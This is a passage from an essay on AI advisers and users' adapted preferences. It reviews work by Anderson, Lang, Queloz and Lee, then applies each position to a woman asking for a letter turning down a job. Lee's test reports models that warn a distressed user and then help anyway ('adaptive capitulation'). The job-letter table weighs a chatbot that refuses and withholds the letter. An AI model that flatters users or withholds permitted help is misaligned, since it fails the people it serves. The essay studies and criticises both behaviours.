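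Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people readily follow personal advice from AI without becoming better off, so measuring later outcomes would be an improvement. It would help a woman who gives up a job to keep the peace and later regrets it. It would do less for a woman who has adapted to her circumstances, because the measures Anderson and colleagues suggest include life satisfaction, and Sen objects that people with few prospects learn to be satisfied with little. If she reported no regret, the developer would conclude that helping her give up the job had worked well. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, proposes recommender systems that aim at what users endorse in the long term, and this proposal has the same difficulty.

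A coach that relies on her stated goals could also coach her in deference. If her goal is to be a good wife as her family understands it, the coach might challenge her for thinking about the job at all. Opting in is the proposal's best protection against paternalism, but the coach will mostly reach people who already have doubts, because someone who sees nothing to question in her life has little reason to choose one. Anderson and colleagues accept that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels can steer people, and they want audits of these. They also note that pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the person.

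Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes an adviser that learns each user's own values. It would keep one model of the person as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and give advice that narrows the gap. When she disowns a value the adviser attributes to her, Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser misunderstood her, she has changed, or she still holds the value but is failing to live up to it. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding, and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, unless she is deceiving herself.

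Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each owe the other reasons. The adviser would ask what she was thinking and feeling, why her old value no longer seems right, and whether she has met similar demands before. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change would need more justification than a small one. The adviser could not veto or coerce her, but it could decline to revise its model until she explained herself. It would also have to accept her testimony as evidence, because it cannot observe her life.

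Lang's standards seem to put the burden of proof in the wrong place when people adapt their preferences. People usually lower their hopes gradually, for reasons that sound sensible at each step, so an adviser applying these standards could accept the whole decline without challenging it. A woman like Vasanti, who puts up with violence for years before deciding that she is entitled to leave, may change her mind in an evening and explain it badly. Her adviser would then ask her to justify herself when she most needed help. Lang does allow that a less settled outlook may be the beginning of a better one, and could answer that "he hit me again" is explanation enough. A developer could also apply the higher standard only to changes that give up options, but that would require a judgment about the person's good, which Lang wants to leave to her.

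Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, argues that personalised advisers risk stabilising domination, because they turn structural injustices into problems of personal aspiration. If a woman's employer pays women less, for example, the adviser might help her become more patient. Queloz also doubts that a person and a machine can reason as equals. The adviser can always tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she may find its perfect recall hard to resist.

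In his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang says that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist, as when 30 friends and relatives all remember the same thing. But friends see a person in different places and moods. If a user's husband reads her phone, her 132 remarks to a chatbot are more like one piece of evidence than 132, because the same pressure may have shaped them all. Lang adds that his adviser would take information only from its user, which would keep out advertisers and governments. It would not keep out a husband whose demands had already shaped what she typed. Lang accepts Queloz's view that preventing domination matters more than perfecting anyone's aspirations. He also agrees that the public should be able to contest the norms such advisers follow, but he rejects building in political duties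 that a user does not hold, since the adviser would then no longer be personal.

### Giving way to a distressed user

Both proposals assume that the assistant can disagree usefully. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested how three models handle a similar situation. In Lee's script, a user says that her day was so hard it felt like dying, and that people treat her as past her prime at 30. She wonders whether people find her ridiculous for having no designer bag, and asks which luxury item would make her look impressive. In other versions, she asks where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with drugs and surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1.

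| Replies out of 300 | Said the purchase, partner or new body would not solve the problem | Helped her pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 279 | 0 |
| GPT | 282 | 274 |
| Grok | 288 | 296 |

Lee considers it a failure for an AI either to withhold all help or to give shopping advice along with a warning. Withholding all help treats the user's goal as illegitimate, while a user who gets both the warning and the advice may take only the advice. Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when an AI agrees that the world judges people unfairly and then uses this as a reason to help with the thing it has just said won't work. Lee recommends that the AI include the smallest possible cue to another way of seeing the problem, without disputing the user's goal.

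The sessions repeated nine conversations at a setting that minimises variation, so they are closer to nine tests than to 900. No real users took part, and Lee has not tested the remedy. The verdict on the helpful replies is also debatable. A friend might say that a bag won't make people kinder and then suggest a good one. Lydia, the attorney who straightens her hair, knows that the standard is unjust and complies because doing so benefits her. An adviser who agreed with her about the injustice and recommended a hairdresser would correctly be treating her as someone making a bargain. Lee's criticism is stronger when a user believes that drugs and surgery will make people respect her, but a short script cannot show which kind of person is asking.

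### The developers' own guidelines

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had published a new "constitution" for Claude, which the model uses in training to criticise and revise its own replies. Anthropic explains that it wants models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. An unofficial *Glossary* paraphrases the constitution's idea of autonomy as respect for people's right to make informed decisions about their own lives. On that reading, the word "informed" could give Claude a reason to tell a woman about part-time work, or a reason to take her decision less seriously because nobody had told her about it.

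*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage saying that Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" than it is for a human. This supports the condition of openness, because hidden steering is worse when it affects many people.

OpenAI publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI said that the document "balances user autonomy with precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse". Elsewhere, OpenAI says that fairness is a reason to be clear about how its models behave, because users should be able to find out why an AI treats them as it does and challenge that treatment. Quietly giving a user's words less weight because she seemed oppressed would be hard to reconcile with that. But none of these statements settles how an AI should treat a woman who decides freely and with good information,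 by standards her family taught her.

Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises an objection that doesn't depend on accuracy. It separates whether Claude can approximate human judgment in narrow cases from whether anyone should describe Claude as exercising judgment. It compares this to autonomous weapons, which some people would oppose even if they were reliable. Applied to adaptive preferences, the objection would rule out an AI that diagnoses them, however accurate it became. It has much less force against an AI that asks a question, supplies a fact and writes the letter.

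### A letter turning down a job

A woman types: "I've been offered a job managing a pharmacy, but my husband doesn't want me to take it. Please help me write a letter saying no." At least five different women could send this message:

- Vera never wanted the job, and her husband's objection is a convenient excuse.
- Joan wants it, but her husband would stop looking after their children in the evenings.
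- Clare wants it, and is afraid that her husband would hit her.
- Ruth grew up believing that wives should not work, and has never wanted to.
- Pam's husband is dying, and she would rather be with him.

Ruth is the only one who may have an adaptive preference. The table applies the main positions to the message, and most of its entries are inferences from more general arguments.

| Position | What the chatbot asks | What it says | What it does | Where it errs |
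|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the request (the concierge) | Nothing | Nothing more | Writes the letter | Joan never hears that the hours might change, and Clare gets no help |
| Mill | Whether she would like an opinion | Its honest view and the facts | Writes the letter whatever she answers | Persuasion could push Clare into a dangerous argument |
| Nussbaum | Whether she could really take the job | That she is owed the opportunity to work | Points to help, then writes the letter | Pam and Vera get a lecture about a right they already have |
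| Khader | What the job would bring and cost her | Nothing about oppression before they have talked | Works out a remedy with her, if she sees a problem | Clare may not answer truthfully if her husband reads her messages |
| The wellbeing coach | What she wants in the long run | Why the refusal may conflict with her goals | Challenges her, then does as she decides | It may mistake Clare's caution for a lack of ambition |
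| Lang's co-reasoning adviser | Whether she has wanted such a job before | Any conflict with what she said earlier | Leaves the decision to her | Ruth has always said the same, so it finds no conflict |
| Lee's minimal cue | Nothing | One remark, such as that she could ask for more time | Writes the letter | One remark is too little for Clare |
| Refusing | Nothing | That her husband is controlling her | Withholds the letter | It insults Pam, and Clare may need the letter that evening |

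A better reply combines parts of several positions. The chatbot could write a short, polite letter declining the job without giving a reason, and in the same message ask when the employer needs an answer and whether she would want the job if her husband were happy with it. It could also offer a second draft that asks for a week to decide, or for shorter hours. A refusal is hard to undo, while asking for a week usually carries little risk. The reply doesn't accuse her husband of anything, which protects Clare if he reads it, and Vera can copy the letter and ignore the rest.

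If Joan says that she would love the job but has nobody to look after the children, the conversation can turn to childcare and shifts. If Clare says that she would want it but he would be furious, the chatbot should ask whether she feels safe, tell her where to get help, and leave the decision about the letter to her, since she is the best judge of what will happen tonight. It should also stop treating the letter as a sign that she doesn't want to work. This is legitimate discounting, but the reason for the letter is fear, not an adapted preference.

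Pam explains about her husband, and the chatbot has no reason to press her. Vera and Ruth both say that they wouldn't want the job anyway. The chatbot cannot tell from their answers alone which of them has adapted, so if it doubted Ruth it would have to doubt Vera too. If Ruth adds that no woman in her family has ever had a job, the chatbot has some evidence of constraint and can fairly treat her refusal as a weak guide to how she would find the work, but it has no better one. It could offer to describe what the job involves, or what other women who started work late have said about it, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. If she comes back a year later worried about money, it should mention paid work among her options, as it would for anybody else.
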